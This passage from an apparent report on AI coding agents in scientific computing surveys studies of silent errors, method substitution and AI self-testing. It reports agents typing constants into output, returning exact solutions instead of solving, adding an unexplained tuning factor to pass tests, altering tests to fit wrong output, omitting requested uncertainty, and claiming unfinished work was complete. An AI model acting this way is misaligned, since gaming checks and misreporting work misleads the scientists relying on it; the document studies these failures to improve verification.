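The LAMMPS scripts show the same rise on the hardest task. Among the five models released before 2026, 1 script in 50 ran and gave wrong results, compared with 9 in 30 among the three released in 2026. Experts checked only the older models' scripts by hand, so the comparison is approximate. On the two easier tasks, every newer-model script that ran as written passed the accuracy checks.

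Park and colleagues report an exception on their most complicated LAMMPS task, depositing copper atoms on a surface. Stronger models raised the pass rate from 34 to 64 per cent, and when experts graded five of those models' scripts, they found two errors that caused visible failures and no silent ones. Five scripts are too few to settle much, but the most common mistake on this task, a badly placed deposition region, causes a visible failure whichever model makes it.

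Most of these results make sense if silent errors first rise and then fall as models improve. A model that can't write working code makes no silent errors, and neither does a perfect one. In between, a model can write programs that run but often give wrong results. GPT-5.2 seems to have been past that stage for the hydrogen molecule, in the middle of it for the Schwinger model, and yet to reach it for the Fermi–Hubbard model. This is an interpretation of a few data points, and nobody has yet followed a series of models through the whole rise and fall on the same tasks.

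The model also only partly explains the rate of silent errors. In *LQCDMASTER*, Gao, Miao and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4, one of the models that Song and colleagues tested, to write programs for lattice quantum chromodynamics, which calculates the properties of particles made of quarks. They gave the model instructions written by experts and a separate tool for the most error-prone algebra. All 70 programs completed a test run, and 63 matched expert-written code to machine precision. Three more differed only by an overall sign or phase. The remaining four were wrong, and the automatic checks had missed them. The silent-error rate was 6 per cent, or 10 per cent if the sign and phase differences count as errors.

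### Where there is no reference answer

Every rate in this section depends on an oracle. Gao and colleagues used experts' programs as theirs, and Song and colleagues used experts' input files. Baresi and colleagues kept their problems small enough for a conventional computer to solve, although people want quantum computers mainly for larger ones. If nobody has solved a problem, researchers can't count how many of an agent's plausible answers are wrong, however many times they run it.

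The rate could well be higher for new problems, which tend to be harder than textbook ones and are less common in a model's training data. But much everyday scientific programming is easier than a benchmark designed to find the limits of the models.

A partial oracle could give a rough estimate of how many programs for unsolved problems are wrong. Suppose a conservation check catches 30 per cent of the wrong programs for solved problems, and 6 per cent of all programs for unsolved problems fail it. If both sets of programs contain the same kinds of mistakes, about 20 per cent of the programs for unsolved problems are wrong. That assumption is hard to test without the answers. Even if it is false, at least 6 per cent of those programs are wrong, as long as correct programs always pass the check.

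Comparing answers also misses errors that don't change the answer. *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* reports on 28 attempts by coding agents to rediscover a known way of identifying particles in simulated data. In 8 of them, the agent's result would have passed a benchmark that checked only the final answer, but the reasoning behind it was wrong and failed when the conditions changed.

Most of the errors in these studies appear to be mistakes, such as a missing term or a misread option, rather than decisions to replace a method, but the studies were not designed to distinguish the two. For example, MooseBench records whether a simulation is steady or changes with time, but not whether it uses Euler's method or Crank–Nicolson. Park and colleagues mention four runs in which the single agent skipped a prescribed step that makes the simulation settle faster. Skipping it doubled the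 computing time for that stage, but a benchmark that compared only the final values might not have detected the omission.

The rates will also date quickly. The newest models in any of these studies came out in April 2026, and stronger ones have since replaced them. If silent errors do rise and then fall, the current models probably make fewer of them on tasks like those in MooseBench. But people give better models harder work, so the rate users experience may not have fallen.

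## When have AI agents replaced the requested method, and how was it found?

Few benchmarks record how a program reached its answer, so people found most known cases of method substitution by reading the code or by closely comparing an agent's work with something they trusted.

### One constant for fourteen coefficients

*Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI published in July 2026, describes eight projects in which people used coding agents on scientific software. In one project, Andrew Bai and Andrew Ho had GPT-5.2 rewrite bayesm, a statistics package popular in marketing research, in Rust. The package uses people's survey choices to estimate coefficients that describe each person's preferences. The rewritten samplers agreed with the originals and ran at least twice as fast.

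Bai and Ho then had the agents add the method of a related package, bayesm.HART, which uses decision trees to predict people's coefficients from their characteristics. Trees can easily fit noise, so the method shrinks their effects towards zero. In the original, the amount of shrinkage adapts to each coefficient's scale, which the program estimates as it runs. The agents' version used one fixed constant for every coefficient.

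A simplified calculation shows why this matters. Suppose one coefficient varies between people by about 4 and another by about 0.5, and the noise in each estimate is half as large as the variation. A standard formula keeps a fraction s²/(s² + n²) of each estimate, where s is the variation and n is the noise, which comes to 80 per cent for both coefficients. A program that assumes s = 1 for both keeps only 20 per cent of the first estimate and 94 per cent of the second. No single value of s gives 80 per cent for both.

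Bai and Ho compared the two versions on an example from the original's documentation, with 946 respondents and 14 coefficients. The two versions' predictions had a correlation of 0.991. The example focuses on the difference between two groups of respondents, which was 2.10 in the original, 1.91 in the new version, and only 0.11 in a simple linear model.

But the project also had a stricter test, which required each coefficient's average to be within 0.25 standard deviations of the original's. Eleven of the 14 coefficients failed, and the most important one was off by 1.20 standard deviations. The number of failures varied with the random seed, but no setting of the constant eliminated them all.

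A high correlation can hide such errors because it mostly reflects the large differences between coefficients. If three coefficients should average −3, 0 and 3, and a program returns −2.7, 0.3 and 2.7, the correlation is 0.998. With a standard deviation of 0.5, all three still fail the stricter test.

Bai and Ho then varied the constant and measured how much of the variation between respondents the model explained.

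| Version | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Original, adaptive shrinkage | 0.214 |
| Rewrite, default constant | 0.152 |
| Rewrite, stronger shrinkage | 0.063 |
| Rewrite, weaker shrinkage | 0.272 |
| Rewrite, 60 trees instead of 30 | 0.129 |

A user could probably have matched the original's 0.214 by choosing a constant between the default and the weaker setting. That would have hidden the problem, as the fitted diffusivity did in the river example. Once the rewrite used adaptive shrinkage again, changing the old constant no longer had an effect.

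Li and colleagues call the fixed constant a "design error". In the same project, the agents also made two ordinary mistakes when they added NUTS, a sampler that follows the gradient of the posterior. One reversed the step sizes, so the sampler took small steps where it needed large ones. This did no visible harm in models whose parameters all had similar spreads, but in another model the sampler failed to converge. The other mistake was in how the sampler builds its path. Comparisons of averages did not reveal it, but simulation-based calibration, which checks where known true values rank among the sampler's draws, showed a bias in one parameter.

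In both cases the program was meant to run NUTS but did so incorrectly. The fixed constant, however, changed the statistical model. Calibration might well have missed this, because a model with fixed shrinkage is a legitimate model with its own prior. If the tester draws the true values from that prior, a sampler that handles the simplified model correctly will pass. To detect the change, the tester would have to draw them from the original model's prior, which requires knowing what the original model is.

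### A correction that matched nothing in the theory

*Physics Is All You Need?* (Nguyen, 2026) describes the development of CLAX-PT, a program module that predicts how galaxies cluster. The coding agent Claude Code wrote about 2,100 lines over 12 working days and 57 sessions, while Nguyen, a physicist, supervised. The reference implementation was an established program, CLASS-PT.

Nguyen recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten of them alone by comparing its results with the reference, and two more after Nguyen noticed that a number was the wrong size. The remaining three needed Nguyen's knowledge of physics.

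Nguyen writes that the tests missed all three, though the first only in part. CLASS-PT has two ways of handling the motion of galaxies, and the agent had chosen the simpler one. It assumes that this motion blurs a pattern in the galaxies equally in every direction, but the blurring is stronger along the line of sight. Six outputs had errors of 8 to 86 per cent, so something was obviously wrong, but the tests didn't show what. The agent spent 33 sessions adjusting coefficients, and each change improved one output and made another worse. Nguyen suggested that the whole design might be wrong, but the agent kept it until Nguyen explained that the blurring depends on direction. The agent then rebuilt the calculation in one session, and the errors fell to 1 or 2 per cent.

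Two outputs still missed the 1 per cent target. The agent multiplied part of a formula by an adjustable number, α, and tried values between 0 and 1. With α = 0.27, all nine outputs were within 1 per cent of the reference and every test passed, so the agent committed the change. The project's written rules forbade "fudge factors", but the agent treated α as a free parameter of an existing formula.

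Nguyen asked what α corresponded to in the theory, or whether it came from CLASS-PT. The agent confirmed that α had no counterpart in the theory and did not come from CLASS-PT. Setting α to 0 pushed other errors above 1 per cent, a sign that α was compensating for a fault elsewhere. Nguyen then traced the fault to one part of the calculation that still used the same blurring in every direction. Changing three lines fixed it, and the module no longer needed an adjustable number. This fix replaced the patch after 50 minutes.

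The same trick would work on the decaying pollutant. Multiplying the Euler result by 1.055 gives the exact answer after ten hours, so the program passes that test. If the rate doubles to 20 per cent an hour, the corrected program gives 11.3 instead of the exact 13.5, an error of 16 per cent. A test at a second decay rate would expose the correction.

Nguyen recommends testing at several sets of cosmological parameters for this reason. But the project had included such tests from the start, and they did not catch α. Nguyen also gives no figures for how wrong the patched module would have been at other parameter values. The case is therefore better evidence for Nguyen's recommendation to set every tuned number to an extreme value and see what breaks.

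The count of 15 is approximate. Nguyen relied partly on memory to decide who had solved what, and says a stricter count would give 13 or 14. The detailed list even includes the addition of α among the ten problems the agent handled alone.

### Other cases in numerical work

In *PRBench*, Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026) asked agents to reproduce the results of 30 physics papers. One paper used the Skyrme–Hartree–Fock method to calculate the structure of atomic nuclei. In this method, each particle moves in a field that depends on all the others, so the program has to keep recalculating the field and the particles until they are consistent. The agent instead calculated how single particles behave in a fixed field. The binding energies and sizes of the nuclei were reasonably accurate, but the energies of individual particles were wrong by 6 to 14 million electronvolts, against a tolerance of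 0.5 million.

Another task required DMRG, a method for simulating many interacting quantum particles. The agent's program had most of the expected parts, but its main stage only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures drew exponential curves from constants typed into the code instead of using the simulation's output, which the task instructions had forbidden. Several figures were wrong by orders of magnitude, as Qiu and colleagues found by comparing them with experts' results.

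The replacement can also be more accurate than the requested method. In *Unmasking shortcut solutions of coding agents on partial differential equations*, Linghu and Wang (2026) gave an agent 290 tasks and a guide that prescribed a finite-difference solver. Most of the tasks used manufactured solutions, so the agent could work out the exact solution from the source terms and boundary values. Of the 1,162 programs that passed, 120 evaluated the exact solution instead of running a solver. Another five ran a solver but returned the exact solution in place of its result. Their errors were below 10⁻¹⁴, far too small to come from a numerical solver.

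The original prompt had not ruled out the shortcut. When Linghu and Wang forbade it, every passing program solved the equation numerically, and 107 of the 125 runs that had used the shortcut still passed. So in most cases the agent could do what the guide asked.

Linghu and Wang also mention an engineering study in which a program was supposed to use plane stress, which suits a thin plate that is free to change thickness. It used plane strain instead, which suits a long body that cannot. The plotted result looked the same as the reference, and the researchers found the change only by comparing the program's code with the reference code.

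In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz describes guiding Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the spray of particles from high-energy collisions. He asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources. Claude left one out because it made the band too wide, then smoothed the curve. The plot looked just as he had hoped, and it resembles the correct plot he eventually published.

Schwartz also found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make plots agree and simplified a formula by following examples that didn't fit his problem. He found these problems by reading the draft closely and questioning details that seemed odd.

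Two other contributors to the OpenAI report describe similar experiences. James Ferguson used an agent to write a library that compresses data from DNA sequencers. The agent repeatedly tried simplified, incorrect methods and wrote invalid tests that passed. Ferguson caught this because he read the code after every round of changes. Philip Ewels combined 15 quality-control tools for RNA data into one program. He did not read all the code, but compared the program's output with that of the original tools. He writes that the agent nearly always knew about the remaining differences but would call them "acceptable".

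### Machine-learning experiments

Agents have also replaced the requested method when reproducing machine-learning research. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited 30 such attempts in *Beyond Execution* and found problems in 17. In one, the agent was supposed to build a system that finds relevant documents and uses a language model to write an answer. The language model would not run, so the agent replaced it with a lookup of exact matches. The lookup gave the expected scores without any training. In another, a download failed, and the agent trained a model from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained one, which made the comparison with other methods meaningless.

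The agent replaced an essential part of the method in only five runs, so the figure of 17 is not a count of replaced methods. The most common problem, in 16 runs, was that the agent stopped early but claimed to have finished. In six runs, it changed the experiment without saying so, for example by shortening the training. Some runs had several problems.

Yu and colleagues also tested their auditing system with parts of it switched off. Removing the check on numerical results lowered the average quality score by 0.7 points, from 44.2 to 43.5, while removing the check on whether the experiment made sense lowered it by 5.5 points. The score covers much more than shortcuts, but the result fits the other cases, in which a good number was weak evidence that the agent had used the right method.

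In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) saw agents simplify their methods in three of four attempts at autonomous research. One agent was supposed to combine a learned model of an environment with a search through possible future actions. When training reached a time limit after 1 per cent of the steps, the agent switched to a simpler, standard learning method and described it as more efficient.

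### Why a replacement escapes notice

The people who found these replacements usually had something to compare the results with. Bai and Ho had the original package, Nguyen had CLASS-PT, and Qiu and colleagues had results from experts. Schwartz had chosen a problem he was confident he could solve himself. A scientist with a new problem has none of these checks. If bayesm.HART had existed only as a description in a paper, Bai and Ho would have had little reason to doubt the replacement model, which distinguished the two groups far better than a linear one.

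**A method's name in the code is weak evidence that the program uses it.** Agents are often better at describing a method than at carrying it out. The best agent in *PRBench* scored 78 per cent for understanding the methods in the papers but only 21 per cent for matching the data. In the pollutant example, a function called "crank_nicolson_step" could multiply the concentration by 0.9, which is Euler's method. A summary based on the names in the code, or on the original request, would then wrongly give the method as Crank–Nicolson. The DMRG program even contained many real components of the method, but its figures didn't depend on them.

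**Checks often test the wrong thing.** The simplified nuclear calculation did well on binding energies and sizes, and the fixed shrinkage on overall correlation, but both failed when someone checked individual particles or coefficients. To choose such checks, users have to know which details depend on the missing part of the method, and those who know that may not need an agent to explain the method. Plots help even less, as Schwartz's uncertainty band and the plane-strain program show.

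In several cases the agent first tried the requested method and gave up when something failed. Qiu and colleagues describe a typical sequence in which the agent writes plausible simulation code, runs into errors or slow convergence, and then fills the output files with approximations or typed-in values. The user may see only those files, so the switch is easy to miss. If this pattern is common, agents will replace difficult methods more often than easy ones, and difficult methods are also the hardest for users to check. The cases suggest this, but nobody has measured it.

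**Reading the code takes time and skill.** Agents can produce thousands of lines in a few days, and people usually use them mainly to save work. Brent Pedersen, another contributor to the OpenAI report, says agents can work so fast that reading even some of the code becomes disappointing. Probably few users read all of it, although none of these studies measured how many do.

Even experts can misjudge complicated code. Linghu and Wang had two specialists read 90 hard-to-follow programs. The specialists agreed that 42 had not properly solved the equation and disagreed about 47 of the others. Linghu and Wang then ran all 90 on modified problems and concluded that every one was a real solver, though some worked only for problems with a particular structure. On a broader set of 250 programs, two experts agreed 96 per cent of the time. Reading can therefore work well for straightforward programs,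 but for complicated ones it may be better to change the problem and check whether the answer changes correctly.

### Misreading or shortcut?

An agent can use the wrong method because it misunderstood the request or chose an easier method, and the finished program may look the same either way.

*FUSION* (2026), which describes an agent for nuclear-physics software, reports what looks like an honest mistake. A general-purpose assistant used the wrong convention for radii in an input file, so every radius was 22 per cent too large. The program printed a smooth curve and no warning, and nothing suggests that the assistant knew about the error. The fixed shrinkage constant could also have been a misunderstanding, and Li and colleagues don't say how the agents described it at the time.

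The DMRG figures are harder to explain as a misunderstanding, because misunderstanding how to simulate quantum particles would not lead an agent to type in the constants of a curve. Schwartz's case is also fairly clear, because Claude left out something he had explicitly asked for.

Claude later told Schwartz "I cheated" about the simplified formula, but such admissions are weaker evidence than the code, because a confession after an accusation may only be what the accuser wants to hear. Schwartz found that, under pressure, Claude would eventually give whatever answer he seemed to want.

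An agent can also take a shortcut knowingly without concealing it. The agent that Trehan and Chopra describe announced its new strategy as it worked. In Nguyen's case, the number α was visible in the code, and the agent answered truthfully when asked about it. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open research problems, describes a more transparent case, in which GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that missed its targets. Instead of trying another approach, it wrote a paper that reported the shortcomings, so the user would not be misled.

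Whether the agent disclosed the change usually matters more to the user than why the agent made it. A clear note in the final report lets the user decide whether the simpler method is good enough. A remark in the middle of a long log is much less useful because the user may never read it.

Explicit instructions help in some settings. Linghu and Wang's ban stopped agents from taking the shortcut in short tasks that each needed one program. In *PRBench*, agents sometimes typed in results despite a ban. Qiu and colleagues think that agents follow their instructions less closely as a long task goes on. That is plausible, but the two studies used different models and problems, so task length may not explain the difference.

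### How typical are these cases?

The cases are few, and they come from projects with unusually careful checks. Li and colleagues collected their eight accounts after the work was done and warn that the accounts are not a representative sample. Nguyen's study covers one project, one agent and one supervisor. Scientists can't report replacements they never discover, and they may not think it worth reporting that an agent did as asked. The cases show that agents sometimes replace the requested method and that the results can pass serious tests, but they don't show how often this happens.

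Linghu and Wang also found evidence of agents doing what they were told. In a further experiment, two newer agents wrote 128 programs for problems with no known formula for the solution, and all 128 solved the equations numerically. But Linghu and Wang counted any real numerical solver as valid, so an agent would have passed even if it used a cruder solver than the one the guide prescribed.

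## Can an AI system check its own scientific code?

A coding agent usually tests its program before handing it over, so the user may receive a list of passed tests along with the plot. The list is useful only if the agent can write tests that catch its own mistakes.

Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, studied this with finite element programs, which divide an object such as a beam or plate into small pieces and calculate how each deforms under load. They gave 15 language models 17 tasks, each describing a function in detail, including its numerical method and the form of its output. The models wrote the function in one part of the study and tests for it in the other. Each model attempted every task five times in both parts and could not run any code.

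A program counted as correct if its output matched a reference implementation's output on inputs the model had not seen. A test counted as successful if it accepted the reference implementation and rejected the faulty versions the researchers had prepared.

| Model | Successful tests | Correct programs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.6% | 82.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.5% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.3% | 54.1% |
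| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.2% | 82.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.9% | 87.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 36.5% | 32.9% |

Claude Fable 5.1 was best at writing programs, but only about half of its tests were successful. GPT-5.6 Luna got barely half of its programs right, yet ranked third of the 15 models at writing tests. Results also varied widely between tasks. All of Fable's tests for a rubber-like material succeeded, but none of its tests for bending plates did.

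Writing tests was sometimes much easier than writing the program. One task asked for the Specht shape functions, formulas that describe how a triangular piece of a plate can bend. Only 4 of the 75 programs for this task were correct, but seven models wrote tests for it that succeeded every time. However, the researchers had given the models a name and a description for each test, so the scores don't show whether a model would have thought of the right test by itself.

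### Why agents submitted wrong programs

Six of the models also worked as agents that could run, test and revise their code before submitting it, which usually helped. In the simpler of two set-ups, all six wrote more correct programs than before, and DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its success rate to 65.9 per cent. Across both set-ups, the agents submitted 926 programs in 1,020 runs. They had checked every program in some way, but 249 (27 per cent) were wrong.

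Hamdi and colleagues sorted the 249 wrong submissions by what was wrong with the checks. Many had more than one weakness.

**Inadequate coverage (73.1 per cent).** GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a program to simulate a vibrating solid and tested it only on a cube lined up with the axes. The tests passed, but the program gave wrong results when the pieces of the solid had distorted shapes. In the test cube, many of the terms that describe a piece's shape are zero, so a mistake in them has no effect.

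**Reliance on generic consistency checks (70.3 per cent).** On the same task, GLM-5.2 checked that its stiffness matrix, which relates forces to displacements, was symmetric and that moving the whole solid produced no internal forces. It treated these results as confirmation that its formulas were right, but the checks are only partial oracles. Both would still pass if every entry in the matrix were twice as large as it should be.

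**Errors shared by the code and the test (28.5 per cent).** Kimi K3 had to write a program to calculate the stress in a metal that hardens as it stretches. It misinterpreted one of the material's parameters in both the program and the expected results for its tests. The program passed those tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks. Knight and Leveson found shared mistakes of this kind between programs written separately, and here Kimi K3 wrote both the program and the tests.

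**Tests altered to fit the output (12.0 per cent).** In a related task, Kimi K3 wrote a test with the correct expected stress. When the program gave a different value, the agent replaced the expected stress with a calculation that matched the wrong output instead of fixing the program. The revised test passed, but the program failed three of the five benchmark checks.

Two other weaknesses were less common: the agent changed the program after its last test in 6.0 per cent of the submissions, and the tests were too lenient in 4.4 per cent. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's tests had a tolerance larger than the displacement it was supposed to check, so a program that always printed zero would have passed.

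AI models assigned these labels, using categories the researchers developed partly by reading more than 20 of the failed runs. Three models judged each case, and a fourth decided the 145 cases on which they disagreed. All of them could see the reference implementation and the benchmark results. That information makes it easy to name a test that would have caught the error, so the figure for inadequate coverage may partly reflect hindsight.

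The percentages also cover only failed submissions. Agents that wrote correct programs may have tested them just as badly, in which case poor coverage would not be a sign of failure. Estimating how much improving the tests would help requires knowing how often the successful agents' tests had the same weaknesses.

### A separate tester

Hamdi and colleagues then divided the work between two agents, a coder and a tester. The coder sends the tester a compiled program, which the tester can run without seeing the source code. The tester writes tests from the task description and reruns them on each new version. It tells the coder which tests failed and suggests what might be wrong. Only the tester can approve the final program.

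In one run, Fable wrote a program for the rubber-like material that agreed with an exact solution for a uniform deformation to about eleven decimal places. Astra, as the tester, found errors with other loads and meshes. Fable corrected one mistake, which reduced the number of failed tests from seven to four. Astra then tried moving every point on the boundary by the same amount. Every point inside should have moved with it, but one did not. Fable traced the violation of this metamorphic relation to a wrong derivative, and the third version passed all 27 tests and the benchmark.

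When Astra wrote the code and Fable tested it, 79 of 85 programs were correct. The study's main measure of reliability is the estimated chance that three attempts at a task all succeed. If four of five programs for a task are correct, only four of the ten possible groups of three contain no failure, so the task scores 40 per cent. Averaged over all tasks, Astra and Fable scored 88.8 per cent, compared with 68.8 per cent for Astra when it wrote each program in one go.

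This comparison does not isolate the effect of having a separate tester. Astra could not run its code in the single-pass version, whereas the pair could run it, revise it and use much more computation. The pair also combined two models. Hamdi and colleagues did not try Astra or Fable alone with code execution, or a tester that could read the source code.

Other results from the study suggest that the tester may account for only part of the improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol improved by the same 20 percentage points, from 52.4 to 72.4 per cent, when it worked alone in the more elaborate agent set-up. Astra was the best model at writing tests, but when it was the tester and Fable the coder, 75 out of 85 programs were correct, only one more than in Fable's single-pass attempts. The chance of three successes rose from 79.4 to 84.7 per cent. With five attempts per task, differences this small could easily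 be due to luck.

The testers approved all 170 programs from the two pairings, and 16 of them were wrong. Fifteen of these came from two tasks in which the coder had to write the Specht shape functions. Both models' tests for these functions had succeeded every time in the test-writing part of the study. The results may differ because the researchers had described the tests in that part, while the testers had to choose their own. The prepared faults may also have been easier to catch than the coders' real ones.

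In *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026), Bhave, Simon and colleagues worry that similar models will make related mistakes in code and tests. They work at Idaho National Laboratory, where the quality plan for MOOSE and programs based on it requires an independent human reviewer. Their guidance allows AI agents to criticise code before the review but not to replace the reviewer.

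### Comparing the code with the request

An automatic check can also compare a program directly with the user's request. In a test by Song and colleagues, an AI model turned the request into a checklist of equations and conditions, then wrote a MOOSE input file. Their software rebuilt the equations from that file and listed every mismatch it found with the checklist, and the model tried to correct them.

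This worked better than repairing files from error messages alone. For the three main models, the share of tasks with an acceptable simulation rose from 35–43 per cent to 57–60 per cent. The share that ran with the wrong physics fell from about 40 per cent to about 30 per cent.

Errors can survive partly because the checklist comes from the model's own reading of the request. Suppose a user mentions that a pollutant evaporates as well as decays, and the model overlooks the evaporation. Neither the checklist nor the input file will then include it, so comparing them will reveal no mismatch. Having experts write the checklist would avoid this, but most users turn to an AI system to save that work.

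The method also depends on reading the equations from the code, as MOOSE's format allows. Song and colleagues have tried the idea on four other specialised languages. An ordinary Python program can spread the same equation over several loops and functions, which makes the equation much harder to reconstruct.

### An AI judge with classical checks

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system in which an AI judge applies standard numerical analysis to code written by another agent. Before the code runs, the judge checks the units and boundary conditions, and whether the chosen method should be stable and converge. After the run, it checks whether the output violates conservation laws, symmetries or physical limits.

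Yang reports results for 134 problems. Without the judge, 42 per cent ended in a wrong answer with no warning. The checks before the run reduced this to 6 per cent, and the checks afterwards reduced it to 1.5 per cent, or two problems. Both involved a point at which a system can settle into more than one state, as when a column can buckle to either side.

There is reason for caution about these figures because Yang is the paper's only author and works for the company developing the system, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. Yang had used 12 of the 134 problems to design the judge's checks and devised another 50 to probe its limits. With so few failures, the true failure rate on similar problems could be above 5 per cent.

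The other 72 problems are better evidence. Twelve outside scientists supplied them from their own research, and a coordinator with no ties to the company collected them all before the system attempted any. The system succeeded on 89 per cent of them with the judge and 53 per cent without it. Three outside researchers have replicated results, but only on the 12 development problems, where success is weak evidence.

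Even if the figures hold up, the judge does not check whether the code uses the numerical method the user requested. Its problem description has six required fields: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting conditions, the quantities to report and the tolerance. None of them specifies the method. A user who requests Crank–Nicolson could therefore receive Euler's method with very short steps, and the judge would have good reason to approve it.

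### When the reference answer is wrong

The best models are now often right when the expert's answer is wrong, which is a reason for optimism. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them for an average of less than $3 each.

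At first, Astra seemed to have got several more problems wrong. The researchers consulted the specialists who had written those problems and found subtle mistakes in the specialists' own solutions, for which Astra had in effect served as a pseudo-oracle. Once the specialists corrected the mistakes, Astra's answers matched in every case.

Models can also find such mistakes by reading. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed the problems and official solutions from the 2025 International Physics Olympiad before a system was tested on them. It found a few errors, which the researchers confirmed and had not seen anyone else point out.

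Faulty references are common enough that they can make the measured error rates of AI systems misleading. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors by models on six physics benchmarks. The physicists traced 194 of them to a faulty question or reference solution and 95 to the grading, leaving 19 real errors by the models. In one case the grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference solution was the equivalent √6P/18.

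In *SCICODE-VERIFIED*, Hu, Deng and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in SciCode, a widely used benchmark for research programming. They counted 192 defects that caused the benchmark to reject correct programs. One test required agreement to within a relative error of 10⁻¹⁵, closer than double-precision arithmetic allows. After the corrections, twelve models' scores on individual steps rose from 45–60 per cent to 84–98 per cent. Benchmark defects may also explain some of the failures in unaudited studies, including those of the finite element programs.

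These results show that a strong model can be an excellent second opinion, but *TheoPhysEval* is an easier setting than most research because the experts already had their own solutions and knew enough to decide which answer was right. They looked for mistakes in their solutions because Astra's answers differed from theirs, so they would not have noticed a mistake that both had made. A user with less expertise and no solution has nothing to compare the model's answer with.

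### Would an AI tester notice a cruder method?

No published study appears to have measured how often an AI tester notices that a coder has replaced the requested method with a cruder but sound one. Hamdi and colleagues specified the method in each task, so a program that used a different method would normally have failed the benchmark. But they did not record how many failures had this cause, and they did not design the faults for the test-writing tasks to measure it.

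Yu and colleagues came closer with their audit of machine-learning experiments. Their system lists the components a method needs, searches the program for them and compares the program's structure with the original algorithm's. But a run counted as clean if it passed the system's own checks, so any replaced method that the system missed would also have counted as clean. Measuring how many it misses would require testing it on programs in which someone had deliberately replaced the method.

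The way the agents failed gives some reason for pessimism. The agents relied heavily on generic consistency checks. Most of these checks test properties of the problem rather than the method, so a cruder method would usually pass them.

A tester may also share the coder's tendency to use a familiar method. One SciCode task specifies an unusual version of a finite element method. Hu and colleagues found that three models from different companies, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.8, all silently replaced it with the textbook version. If one of these models had tested another's program, it might well have treated the textbook result as correct. Repeating the equations just before the models wrote the code kept them to the specified version, so reminding both the coder and the tester of the exact request may help.

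Similar errors occur in pure calculation. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the stronger models usually apply the right physics but sometimes give a familiar textbook result instead of the one requested. In *TheoPhysEval*, two of the weaker models found a paper on a closely related problem in five dimensions and used its formulas unchanged, though the question was about four dimensions.

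A tester that knows which method the user requested can often check with very little computation whether the program uses it. Suppose the pollutant program starts at 100 milligrams per litre and takes a single one-hour step. Crank–Nicolson must give 100 × 0.95/1.05, or about 90.476, while Euler's method gives exactly 90. To test for Crank–Nicolson, the tester should compare the output with 100 × 0.95/1.05, not with the equation's exact solution, which is about 90.484. A program that uses the right method will differ from the expected value only by round-off, so the tolerance can be extremely tight. The test needs no access to the source, and a model that can write the program can surely do this calculation.

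It is less clear whether the tester should see the source code. A tester that can't read it won't be misled by function names, but it can't see a hard-coded constant or a simpler solver that takes over only when the main one fails. Using two testers, one with access to the source and one without, might catch more replacements than either alone, though this is untested.

A tester also needs a way to report that a result is acceptable but the method is not the one requested. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) describes an audit of AI-produced research that includes such a verdict for mathematics, used when a claim is true but the AI system has proved it by a different argument from the author's. The auditor first writes down the claim in the author's own words and notes whether the argument has to stay the same. For numerical code, the equivalent would be to record at the start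 whether the user needs a particular method or only an accurate answer. Without this record, a tester that sees an accurate answer has no reason to object to a different method.
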